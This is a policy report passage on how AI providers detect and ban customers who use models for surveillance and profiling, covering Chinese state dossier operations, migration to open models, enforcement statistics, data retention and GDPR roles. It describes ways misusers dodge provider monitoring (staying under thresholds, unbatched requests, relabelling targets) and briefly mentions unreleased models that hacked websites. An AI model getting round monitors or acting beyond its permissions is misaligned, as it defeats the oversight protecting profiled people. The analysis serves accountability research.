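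A refused request is also evidence about the customer. Few people ask for a police report on petitioners, so a provider could review the account as soon as the model refuses. The review need not lead to an immediate ban, because a human rights researcher might request a similar report to study it. Anthropic does not say whether the refusal in this case led to a review, or how soon after the refusal it banned the account.

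In another of the three operations, which Anthropic does not identify, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to run an automated monitoring system that queried a government surveillance database and sent daily reports to supervisors. Its targets included "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", a well-known account that publishes protest footage and censored news from China. Separately, a local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, a request Anthropic considers the most serious part of the case.

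The bureau turned its procedure into a manual for using AI, with instructions that openly described the work as intelligence analysis for the Chinese state, so Anthropic did not have to infer the purpose. If Anthropic's safeguards missed many sessions of work like this, they would presumably have even more trouble detecting a landlord who asks about a tenant without giving a reason.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in these cases and says it is using the findings to develop new safeguards and train its models. It has not published a test showing how the improved versions handle the same requests.

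### How long the operations ran

A religious-affairs office in China used Claude for work that many teams of analysts had once done. The office compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and people connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Some were prominent, but others were private citizens, and one was an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. The office used a template for the dossiers to gather scandals and "grab handles", meaning facts officials could use as leverage. It also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings.

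Anthropic puts the office's output at thousands of investigations a month. Even at 2,000 a month, the office would have completed about 470 a week before the ban. The number of people affected may be smaller, since one person could have been investigated several times. The monthly figure comes from the report's overview, and Anthropic does not explain in the case study whether it counted the investigations itself or relied on something the users wrote.

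Another customer produced daily briefings for Chinese officials. Anthropic believes, with medium confidence, that the customer was a contractor working for government clients. An automated process collected from 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity and rewrote them in official terminology. The briefings presented dissidents, ethnic minorities, and labour and student activists as threats to stability. Some briefings recommended enforcement measures that only a state could carry out.

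The contractor also kept successive versions of an operating manual. This suggests that the system had run long enough to need revision, though a careful engineer might keep versions from the first day. Its instructions told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. Daily profiling with a fixed template and an openly stated government purpose should be among the easier kinds to notice in an account review.

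Anthropic does not say how long it took to notice either operation, only that it identified and disrupted its surveillance cases between January and July 2026. For these two, it does not give the date of the first violation, when it first became suspicious, or how many documents were produced before the ban. Both could have run for a few weeks or for more than a year. Anthropic may also have spotted them early and left the accounts open while it investigated, which would be a different problem from failing to detect them.

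Anthropic gives dates or durations for some other cases. The hacking campaign in Vietnam lasted nine months, and the developers of the Russian drone swarm opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the weapons work in mid-May. Anthropic gives no similar details for the Chinese surveillance offices, so the evidence that it acted late is their large output and settled routine rather than a measured delay.

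Anthropic does sometimes act sooner, as when it caught the S2T platform at the pilot stage. But even an early ban comes too late for anyone the customer has already profiled, because the customer keeps the dossiers it has completed.

### Moving to other models

Some customers carry on with other models after a provider bans them. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that the company had seen people move to open-source models after its safeguards or enforcement created too much friction. He did not say how many had moved or how well they managed afterwards.

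Axios also mentions that Mali's government deployed its platform on other models, but a ban may not have prompted the move. Anthropic's description suggests that the platform, Lakana 360, already ran on local models when Anthropic closed the account. Other customers also had alternatives. A Chinese researcher developing software to target air defences ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude, and a weapons group in Yemen had already built offline simulation tools.

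#### "Cyber special operations"

In February 2026, OpenAI described the best-documented case of an operation going ahead after a model refused to help. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement was working on "cyber special operations", the user's term for a campaign to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused the user's request for help planning an operation to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister.

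About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the operation. The report broadly followed the earlier plan, with sections on immigration, living costs, US tariffs and Takaichi's supposed links to the far right. OpenAI then found matching hashtags and cartoons, which had begun to appear on X, Pixiv and Blogspot in late October. They did not seem to come from OpenAI's models.

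It is not clear that another model replaced ChatGPT. The user already had a detailed plan when asking for help, and another report claimed that the user's province had 300 people working on such operations. Those people could have carried out the plan without another model. The user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

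The operation against Takaichi attracted little attention. The videos that OpenAI found had single-digit view counts, and the most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The platforms may therefore have limited the operation more than OpenAI's refusal did.

Profiling does not need an audience in the same way. The user's reports also described AI systems for monitoring and profiling people, and a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. A platform or web host can remove a public website, but no outside company can intercept a dossier passed between government offices or from a background-check firm to a landlord.

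#### A hacker who used DeepSeek

A hacking case from July 2026 is a useful comparison, although it did not involve profiling. *AI Runs the Hack* (Paganini, 2026) describes how a Chinese-speaking hacker had DeepSeek find vulnerable targets and attack them with almost no human direction. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's models had refused some of the hacker's requests, and OpenAI's safety systems had disabled a linked account before outside researchers shared any information with the company.

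The attacks took place even though OpenAI's safeguards had worked from OpenAI's point of view. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered them only because the hacker made a mistake. No published evidence establishes whether the hacker chose DeepSeek because of OpenAI's refusals. Unit 42 found that the hacker had also set up several other Chinese models, apparently to compare them.

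The hacker used DeepSeek through the company's own API rather than running the model on a private machine, so DeepSeek could have monitored the requests, as OpenAI did. A user who switches providers may still be visible to the new one.

### Do bans still raise costs?

A ban may be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop an operation, because it may make the operation more expensive and the investigation may reveal something about the people behind it. Both effects are plausible, but the first depends partly on how much worse the operator's alternatives are.

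The Chinese cases are some indirect evidence that losing Claude is a setback for users. The offices could have used Chinese open-weight models, which are free to download and don't require a VPN. They chose Claude, presumably because they found it better or more convenient, even though Anthropic does not offer it in China and might ban them. Klein's remark about friction also implies that some people tried to stay with Claude before they switched.

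That advantage may already have shrunk. The research group Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many tests of general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares their hacking skills, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for models released up to June 2026. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 other tests, some of them with questions that are not publicly available. Their estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones are as follows:

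| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| The same | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private tests may mean that open-weight models do better on questions their developers have seen. AISI found that the gap in hacking skills was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since narrowed, but it warns against applying its results to other abilities.

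Even if the longest of these estimates is right, people have little protection against profiling, because much of the work does not need the newest models. Chen and colleagues' profiling agent worked well on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which score 129 and 147 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 152. The uncertainty ranges for Gemini and Kimi overlap, and the index does not measure profiling, but a developer who lost access to GPT-4o and Gemini could probably build a similar agent with Kimi. Wen and Li's tests provide more direct evidence, because open-weight models were among the best at naming people.

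Switching to an open model may reduce running costs. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on DeepSeek's advertised price. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that businesses can use cheaper models for summarising text and extracting data, which are also central to profiling. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work. If that is right, many developers who have never broken a provider's rules will use open models simply to save money.

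The main costs of a ban are therefore the work of moving and any loss of quality. These depend on what the customer was using the model for:

| Use | What a ban takes away | How hard it probably is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software, as in Mali | Help with repairs and new features | Hardest for someone who cannot program without the model |
| Summarising and scoring, as in the religious-affairs office | The model that does the daily work | Fairly easy, because the templates can be reused |
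| Translating live conversations, as in Syria | Language skills during contact with targets | Easy in common languages, perhaps harder in dialects |

Bans are probably most disruptive when they interrupt difficult engineering, but they have to come before the product works. They can interrupt daily analysis at any stage, though another model can more easily take over that work. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that, in hacking, open-weight models speed up expert users but cannot run a whole campaign on request. The DeepSeek case suggests that skilled users can now automate a large part of a campaign.

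Nobody has published the data needed to determine how much a ban disrupts an operation, such as how many days it stopped or how much its output fell afterwards. Providers may not know either, because they usually can't see what a customer does after a ban. A later leak from the operation, or the customer's return under another name, could reveal part of this.

#### What providers learn

The evidence that investigations produce useful intelligence is stronger. A tip from OpenAI, for example, led Anthropic to the Kenyan posting operation. In the "cyber special operations" case, OpenAI linked the user's reports to the website about dissidents, which it had first exposed in 2024. Those reports also described operators impersonating US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident and forging documents from a US county court. Other companies and the people targeted could use such details to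 recognise similar attempts.

But OpenAI got most of this information from watching the account, not from closing it. If it had banned the user right after the first refusal in October, it would not have seen the later status report in that account and might never have learned that the operation against Takaichi went ahead. OpenAI does not say whether it left the account open deliberately.

Waiting is much harder to justify when the customer is profiling people. Every extra week of observation would have given the religious-affairs office time for hundreds more investigations. A provider could reduce the harm by blocking the answers while it continues to study the requests, but this would give the customer a reason to leave. If customers expect monitoring and do their sensitive work on their own machines from the start, the provider may learn nothing.

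#### Small deployers after a ban

FoloToy quickly moved to another chatbot, which suggests that a small profiling business would not need a government's resources to switch models. YouTube-Tools may never have used a provider's API.

A ban could still deter a small business more than it deters a state security office. The business may lose its other products too, and its customers may ask why the service stopped. An owner who misunderstood the rules might add a consent form instead of looking for a more permissive provider. Investigators would probably learn less from such a case, because one tenant-screening firm is unlikely to lead them to a network of others.

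There is no published record of what small profiling businesses do after a provider bans them. Klein's remarks concern the kinds of customer that Anthropic's threat investigators pursue, and FoloToy sold toys rather than profiling services. Providers could learn more by checking a month after each ban whether the product is still on sale and which model it uses. For a product with a public website, that might take an investigator a few minutes.

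## What do providers disclose about their enforcement?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish enforcement figures every six months. Neither company separates API customers from app users in these figures or gives a separate count for surveillance or profiling. The figures therefore don't show how many small deployers have lost access for profiling people, or whether any have.

### The half-yearly figures

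The latest figures come from Anthropic's Transparency Hub and its report on government requests, and from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 11.4 million (January to June 2026) | Not listed |
| Appeals against bans | 398,000, of which 42,000 succeeded (January to June 2026) | Not listed |
| Government requests for user data | 22 (July to December 2025) | 794 (January to June 2026) |
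| Child-safety reports | 15,079 (January to June 2026) | 126,597 (January to June 2026) |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and far more of the appeals succeeded.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
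| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic does not explain the jump. It could reflect more users, a wave of automated sign-ups or a more aggressive detector. The higher success rate of appeals suggests that the new bans were less accurate, though Anthropic may have reversed some to give people a second chance. Only about one in 29 banned accounts led to an appeal, so the number of mistakes among the others is unknown.

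The total also mixes very different violations. In August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only its usage policy as grounds for a ban, but by January 2026 it had added its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The total may therefore include people who signed up from an unsupported country as well as stalkers. If Anthropic had banned 1,000 profiling products in the first half of 2026, they would have made up less than 0.01% of the total.

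Government requests for user data are a poor guide to providers' enforcement, because they depend on what the police are investigating. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 309 requests and disclosed data in response to 209 of them. Anthropic disclosed data in response to 9 of the 22 it received, and received 7 requests to preserve data. Some of these cases may have involved stalking, but neither company breaks the requests down by suspected offence.

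Child-safety reports are more informative because Anthropic publishes how it found the abuse material. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, 12,614 came from matching images against databases of known abuse. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet in a database.

Trends in these reports are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported 613 items in the first half of 2025. It has since added the classifier and started counting reports instead of items, so the increase doesn't measure how much abuse grew. OpenAI notes that it may file several reports about the same user or image.

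Google, Microsoft and Mistral do not appear to publish comparable totals for bans over AI misuse. Google and Microsoft publish counts of government data requests, but these cover all their services and do not separate out requests about AI customers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that Google once disclosed having taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. That disclosure is more than two years old and probably out of date, but it is more specific than what most companies disclose.

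Threat reports describe individual cases in much more detail but don't give totals. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) credits Anthropic's misuse reports with documenting the company's detection methods. The reports do this for several hacking and fraud cases, but not for the main profiling cases.

### More detail where EU law requires it

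The EU's Digital Services Act requires some online services to report how they moderate content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes data on ChatGPT, its search feature, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video tool Sora. OpenAI breaks its actions down by type of violation, detection method and restriction imposed, and publishes median times in hours.

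The list of services does not include the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is even narrower and covers only certain features of claude.ai from May to December 2025. Neither report covers a small firm that builds a people-search product on either company's API.

Even the figures for consumer services need careful reading. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, and it counts two actions when it removes an item and also closes the account. Its median for a broad category of violation is the median of the subcategory medians, regardless of how many cases each subcategory contains. Still, the reports show that both companies can break down enforcement data in ways that they don't in their half-yearly totals.

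### The 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

Anthropic has published much more about hacking than about profiling. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each customer had done, identified the techniques involved and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

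About two thirds of the customers used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. These 54 had an average risk score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group.

The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up how threatening the customer seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of customers with at least a medium score rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues think attackers were using Claude for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

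Unlike Anthropic's totals, the study also breaks customers down by how they reached the model. Of the 832, 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Risk scores were similar for customers who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools.

These percentages may not hold for all cyber bans. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) were a subset of those it banned, chosen because it had enough detail to assess their techniques. A coding tool that runs commands probably leaves a fuller record than a few questions in a chat window, so the selection may overstate Claude Code's share. Guru and colleagues also don't report how many accounts were found by automated systems and how many by investigators, or how long either took.

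#### A similar dataset on profiling

A provider could do the same for accounts banned for profiling, recording for each one:

- whether the customer inferred attributes, named pseudonymous people, scored them or monitored them
- how many people the customer profiled, and whether they were public figures
- whether the data was public, bought, leaked or stolen
- whether the customer was a government, a criminal group, a business or a private person
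- whether the customer used an app, the API or a cloud platform
- whether the model had refused any requests, and whether the product was already in use

Even 200 accounts would be enough to answer some basic questions. If the dataset included 60 tenant-screening or people-search firms, the published cases would misrepresent whom providers catch. If it included none, that would suggest that providers either miss such firms or leave them alone. If almost all the accounts belonged to chat users, that would support the suspicion that providers learn a customer's purpose much more from conversations than from a product's API requests.

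The method would need some changes to cover profiling. Profiling has no widely used equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK, so the provider would first have to define the categories.

The risk score would also work poorly for profiling. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that someone who unintentionally creates a dangerous exploit still scores high enough to attract attention. Suppose each part runs from 0 to 1, and an honest recruiter's tool scores 0 for intent, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.6 for potential impact. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 1.5 out of 3. Adding makes sense for an exploit, which is dangerous whoever holds it. But a candidate summary is mostly harmless in a recruiter's hands, so an additive score would rate many legitimate businesses as medium risks.

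### Why a count of bans is not a detection rate

Even if a provider published every ban for profiling, outsiders could not work out the share of violators it catches:

$$d = \frac{B}{B + M}$$

Here B is the number of violators the provider bans and M is the number it misses. Suppose a provider correctly bans 2,000 accounts for profiling. It caught 80% of violators if it missed 500 others, but only 10% if it missed 18,000. It would publish the same figure in both cases.

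A provider could estimate M by having staff review a random sample of accounts it has not banned. If it has a million such accounts and the reviewers find 8 violators among 10,000, M is about 800 and the detection rate is about 71%. With only 8 violators found, sampling error alone means the detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 56% to 85%. The true rate is also likely to be lower than the estimate, since reviewers would miss violators whose requests look innocent.

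Tips from outside offer an easier way to estimate a provider's detection rate. If journalists and victims report 40 profiling products in a year and the provider had already flagged 10 of them, its detection rate is around 25%. This assumes that the products outsiders notice are about as easy for the provider to detect as the rest. They may well be easier to detect, because a product with a public website is easier for everyone to find.

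### The missing figures

Calculating a detection rate from a count of bans requires an estimate of the violations the provider missed. Four other figures would show how quickly, how accurately and where a provider enforces its rules. The table compares these figures with the closest ones Anthropic or OpenAI has published.

| Missing figure for profiling | What it would show | Nearest published figure |
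|---|---|---|
| Median time from first violation to detection | How many people a customer can profile before a ban | OpenAI's median times to act, for consumer services in the EU |
| Source of the first signal | Whether the provider's own monitoring works, or outsiders find most cases | Anthropic's split for child-safety reports |
| Share of appeals upheld | How often bans hit legitimate products | Anthropic's 11%, for all violations together |
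| Share of bans by access route | Whether providers catch API products or mainly app users | The 80% for Claude Code, for selected cyber cases |

Providers should measure time to detection from the first violation. A provider that measured from the first complaint could report a median of two hours even if the products had been running for a year.

Anthropic lists the kinds of leads that first alert it to possible violations but gives no numbers for them. If, for example, outsiders supplied 70% of the leads on profiling products, the provider's own monitoring would be unlikely to catch a contractor who never advertises.

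Each figure can mislead without the others. A provider that banned only the most blatant offenders would have few bans overturned on appeal. One that found ten easy cases on the first day and missed everything else would have a short median detection time.

### Outside assessments

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because many of the questions were new or stricter.

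Five of the questions concern usage policies. Anthropic satisfied all five, Google four, and OpenAI and Mistral three each. Microsoft declined to take part. All four companies got credit for stating who may use their models and for what, so OpenAI and Mistral each satisfied only one of the other three questions. Those cover how a company enforces its policy, whether it publishes enforcement statistics, and how its rules vary between regions.

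Anthropic's full marks don't show that it discloses its enforcement in detail, because a company can earn the index's point for enforcement statistics by publishing a single total for all bans. The 2025 edition also dropped the questions on whether companies explain their decisions and allow appeals. In the previous year, 8 of 14 companies had disclosed whether users could appeal.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations. It rates progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading companies and limited among the rest. It also finds that providers report child abuse material, but that the prevalence of other misuse, which would include profiling, remains unknown.

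#### Regulators and assessors with inside access

US regulators may soon see more than the companies disclose to the public. On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify. An agency spokesperson confirmed the investigation to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

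The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices, so it might object if a company advertised strict safeguards but its documents showed that it seldom enforced them. However, its investigation followed incidents in which the companies' own unreleased models hacked websites, so it may give little attention to customers who profile people. Companies' answers to the agency's demands for information also normally stay confidential unless a lawsuit makes them public.

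Both companies also gave outside assessors closer access in autumn 2026. Anthropic let in staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. METR's November assessment of Anthropic measured how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not whether Anthropic catches customers who break its rules. Neither company has announced an outside audit of its bans for profiling.

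### Would more detail help violators?

The main argument for secrecy is that violators would use details of enforcement to avoid detection. This is clearly right for some details, such as the settings of Clio, Anthropic's clustering system. If a provider announced that it reviews accounts after 50 suspicious requests a week, some customers would soon stay just below that threshold.

The argument is much weaker for totals published months later. A stalker would learn nothing useful from reading that a provider banned 340 accounts for profiling last spring. Anthropic already publishes how many child-safety reports come from image matching and how many from a classifier, even though evasion there would do terrible harm. Guru and colleagues went further and described which hacking techniques distinguish the riskiest customers, even though Anthropic was expanding its detection of those same techniques.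 Social media companies, which face many determined spammers, also regularly publish details of their enforcement, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* points out.

Two of the missing figures would be riskier to publish because they could help violators. If the median detection time were 40 days, the operator of a deanonymisation service could estimate how long a new account might last. A breakdown of bans by access route could reveal which route is least policed. If only 2% of bans for profiling involved the API, some violators would conclude that the API was the safest route, though the figure might be low just because few of them used it. A provider could instead publish broad ranges, such as "one to three months", or give the exact numbers to an auditor who publishes only a judgement.

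Wan and colleagues similarly argue that companies can describe in general terms how they protect models from theft with little risk, despite companies' worry that doing so will weaken their security. They note that Anthropic and Google both disclose enough on this subject to earn the point, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

The risk of harming an innocent business is a better reason for leaving out names, but Guru and colleagues anonymised all 832 accounts and still published useful results. A provider with very few cases could combine its figures from several half-years so that nobody could identify a firm.

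Companies also have reasons for withholding enforcement data that do nothing to protect the public. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks can expose a company to lawsuits, and one company that declined to take part in their index said its team was too busy. A low count of profiling bans would also embarrass a provider, because readers would wonder how many violators it had missed. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* raises the possibility that some firms publish a policy mainly for public relations, since they can do so without spending money on enforcement. The large numbers of bans make that implausible for Anthropic's policy as a whole, but no published figure excludes it for the rules on profiling by ordinary businesses.

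## What does detection cost customers in privacy?

To find customers who profile people, a provider must also examine the traffic of customers who don't. Many of those customers expect their traffic to be confidential, and much of it is about other people. If a provider keeps the dating-safety app's requests for a month to spot a stalker, it holds a copy of every report the app wrote that month, and those reports describe the people the monitoring is supposed to protect.

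When Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its strongest models in June 2026, it expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. It went ahead because it considered storage essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

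### What providers keep and who may read it

| Service | What it keeps for abuse monitoring | Who may read it | Who can get less monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Most traffic, up to 30 days | Software and OpenAI staff | Customers OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic API | Traffic for up to 30 days, or at least 30 for Fable and Mythos; flagged content for up to two years | Software and Anthropic staff | Customers Anthropic approves |
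| Gemini API | Prompts and answers, 55 days | Software, and Google staff if flagged | None described |
| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days; all traffic for up to 30 days with some advanced models | Software, and Google staff if flagged | Mainly customers with a negotiated master agreement |
| Microsoft Azure | Samples of flagged traffic, with no stated period | AI models, then Microsoft staff if necessary | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme |
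| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing for most models; up to 30 days for some | Software, and AWS staff for flagged Fable traffic | Anyone, for most models |

Most of these periods have exceptions. OpenAI may keep its logs longer if the law requires it, or to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's descriptions of its retention differ slightly. An older help page, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, promises deletion within 30 days, while the newer *API and data retention* states that Anthropic doesn't keep prompts and answers by default, except for Fable and Mythos. These can both be true if 30 days is a maximum.

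It can also be unclear which company holds the data. According to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, customers who use Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud must share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the data stays within the cloud provider's environment. A deployer therefore can't promise clients with certainty that only Google can see their data.

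Microsoft describes its limits on human reviewers in the most detail. AI models review suspicious samples first, without storing them. If human review is needed, the reviewer can open only prompts that were flagged or belong to a suspicious pattern. The reviewer retrieves them by request number, on a secured workstation, after a manager approves. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. These rules make casual browsing difficult, but approved reviewers still see the text.

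Flagged content usually gets the least privacy, even though most flags can be wrong when few customers break the rule. In the earlier invented example, a detector wrongly flagged 9,990 accounts. If each had sent material about 200 different people, the provider could store data on about two million people because of false alarms. Many of them would be job applicants, since Anthropic's classifiers have tended to flag CVs.

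### Who can opt out

Large customers can often avoid human review that small deployers can't. Google Cloud has the clearest rule, which by default exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging for most of Google's own models, but not customers who accepted the online terms. Microsoft offers reduced monitoring only to customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme. OpenAI and Anthropic decide case by case and send applicants to their sales teams.

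Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system for keeping monitoring data in the customer's storage, with more than 100 customers. Anthropic says it spoke to a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Other organisations can apply, but Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that applying doesn't guarantee access. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable with zero data retention for "their own internal business applications", according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. A two-person firm that sells a screening tool to landlords probably wouldn't qualify, because its clients use the tool.

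OpenAI lets customers store their data in Europe only after it has approved them for one of its alternatives to ordinary monitoring. A small European firm that can't get approval therefore can't choose European storage either.

Amazon is the main exception. Any Bedrock customer can switch to zero retention with a single command and without approval, and AWS gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model that allows it. Zero retention for Fable requires approval, which Anthropic controls. So a lone developer, including one who secretly profiles people, can get roughly the same privacy as a bank by using a slightly weaker model.

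Providers have some reasons to trust large customers more. They know who these customers are, and the customers have compliance staff and would lose a lot in a public scandal. OpenAI also makes customers with reduced monitoring responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. But none of this shows that a large company isn't profiling people. A big employer could rate its staff's social media posts just as a small one could, and would affect many more people. A freelance reporter with leaked documents may also need confidentiality more than most large companies do. The current arrangements seem to reflect customers' bargaining power at least as much as the risk they pose.

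### Which checks still work without storage

Even customers with zero data retention don't escape monitoring entirely. Several checks need no stored prompts, or are exceptions to the promise not to store them:

- The model can still refuse a request.
- Anthropic's real-time classifiers still examine all traffic, and Anthropic keeps their results.
- Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention.
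- OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material.
- Microsoft's software can review prompts as they arrive, and Microsoft may restrict a customer or ask them to turn human review back on if it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude their batch services from zero data retention, and Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days. A product that scores thousands of people in batches would therefore leave a record, though its developer could avoid this by sending the requests one at a time.

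If Anthropic kept only classifier results, it would mainly lose the ability to compare requests. The watchlist builder described earlier sent the same 25 accounts 40 times, while the market researcher sent about 995 different ones. Both might appear as 40 requests marked "possible profiling", without the names that would distinguish them.

A provider could keep something in between. For one restricted Gemini model, Google Cloud turns traffic into "anonymized shingles", a term that normally means short, overlapping pieces of text that software compares to find repetition. A provider could also replace each account name with a code generated with a secret key, then count how often each code recurs. This would show that a customer kept returning to the same 25 people, without the provider storing a readable list of them. But anyone with the key could check whether a particular person was on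 the list, and a customer could defeat the count by giving the accounts new labels each week.

Storage alone isn't enough to detect profiling either. Microsoft says its pattern detection depends on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the customer shows signs of intending harm, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards. A politely worded background report might score low on all three. Microsoft also acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review.

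OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", but it must first give written notice. The operator of a deanonymisation service could stop when the notice arrived, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it would consider such a service a severe risk.

### Processor or controller?

European data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a recruiter sends CVs to a model, the recruiter is normally the controller and the provider is the processor. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) both name the provider as the processor.

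Abuse monitoring fits poorly with the provider's role as a processor acting on the deployer's instructions. A deployer who sells secret background checks hasn't asked to be investigated. The provider chooses what to look for, how long to keep it and whom to ban. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing.

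Providers can reply that customers agree to the monitoring when they accept the terms, and that keeping a service safe is part of supplying it. OpenAI (2024) took this position in its earlier terms, which listed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the things it did on the customer's behalf. OpenAI's current addendum, in force since January 2026, doesn't mention abuse monitoring. Anthropic's addendum covers maintaining the security and integrity of its services, and allows it to keep data after a contract ends if this is necessary "to combat harmful use".

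An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* put usage details, including records of triggered safety filters, under terms that treat Google and the customer as separate controllers.

The providers' argument is fairly convincing for stolen credentials, because the customer wants the provider to find the thief, but much weaker when the customer is the suspect. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, looks at who actually makes the decisions rather than at the labels in a contract. By that test, a provider that keeps a customer's prompts to decide whether to ban the customer looks like a controller. No European court appears to have settled the question for AI providers.

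Whether a provider is the controller of its monitoring records affects how it must handle a request from the person profiled. Suppose a woman suspects that a product built on Claude has a file on her, and she asks Anthropic for her data. Anthropic's addendum commits it to forwarding such requests to the customer, which could alert the person profiling her. OpenAI also informs the customer, and won't answer the request itself without the customer's permission. If the provider were the controller of its monitoring records, it would have to respond to her directly about those records, subject to the law's exceptions.

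A controller also needs its own legal basis, which for abuse monitoring would probably be a legitimate interest in preventing harm. The provider would have to weigh that interest against the interests of the people in the data. For sensitive data, such as political opinions or health, the GDPR requires a further exception. A watchlist of protesters consists largely of political opinions, so a provider could find such records the hardest to justify keeping, even though it has the most reason to keep them.

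The contracts don't deal with this problem. Anthropic lists "None" under the special categories of data it expects to process. OpenAI says it intends to receive no sensitive data, though users may include some unexpectedly. Neither description fits a product that infers strangers' politics from their posts.

### The New York Times and OpenAI's logs

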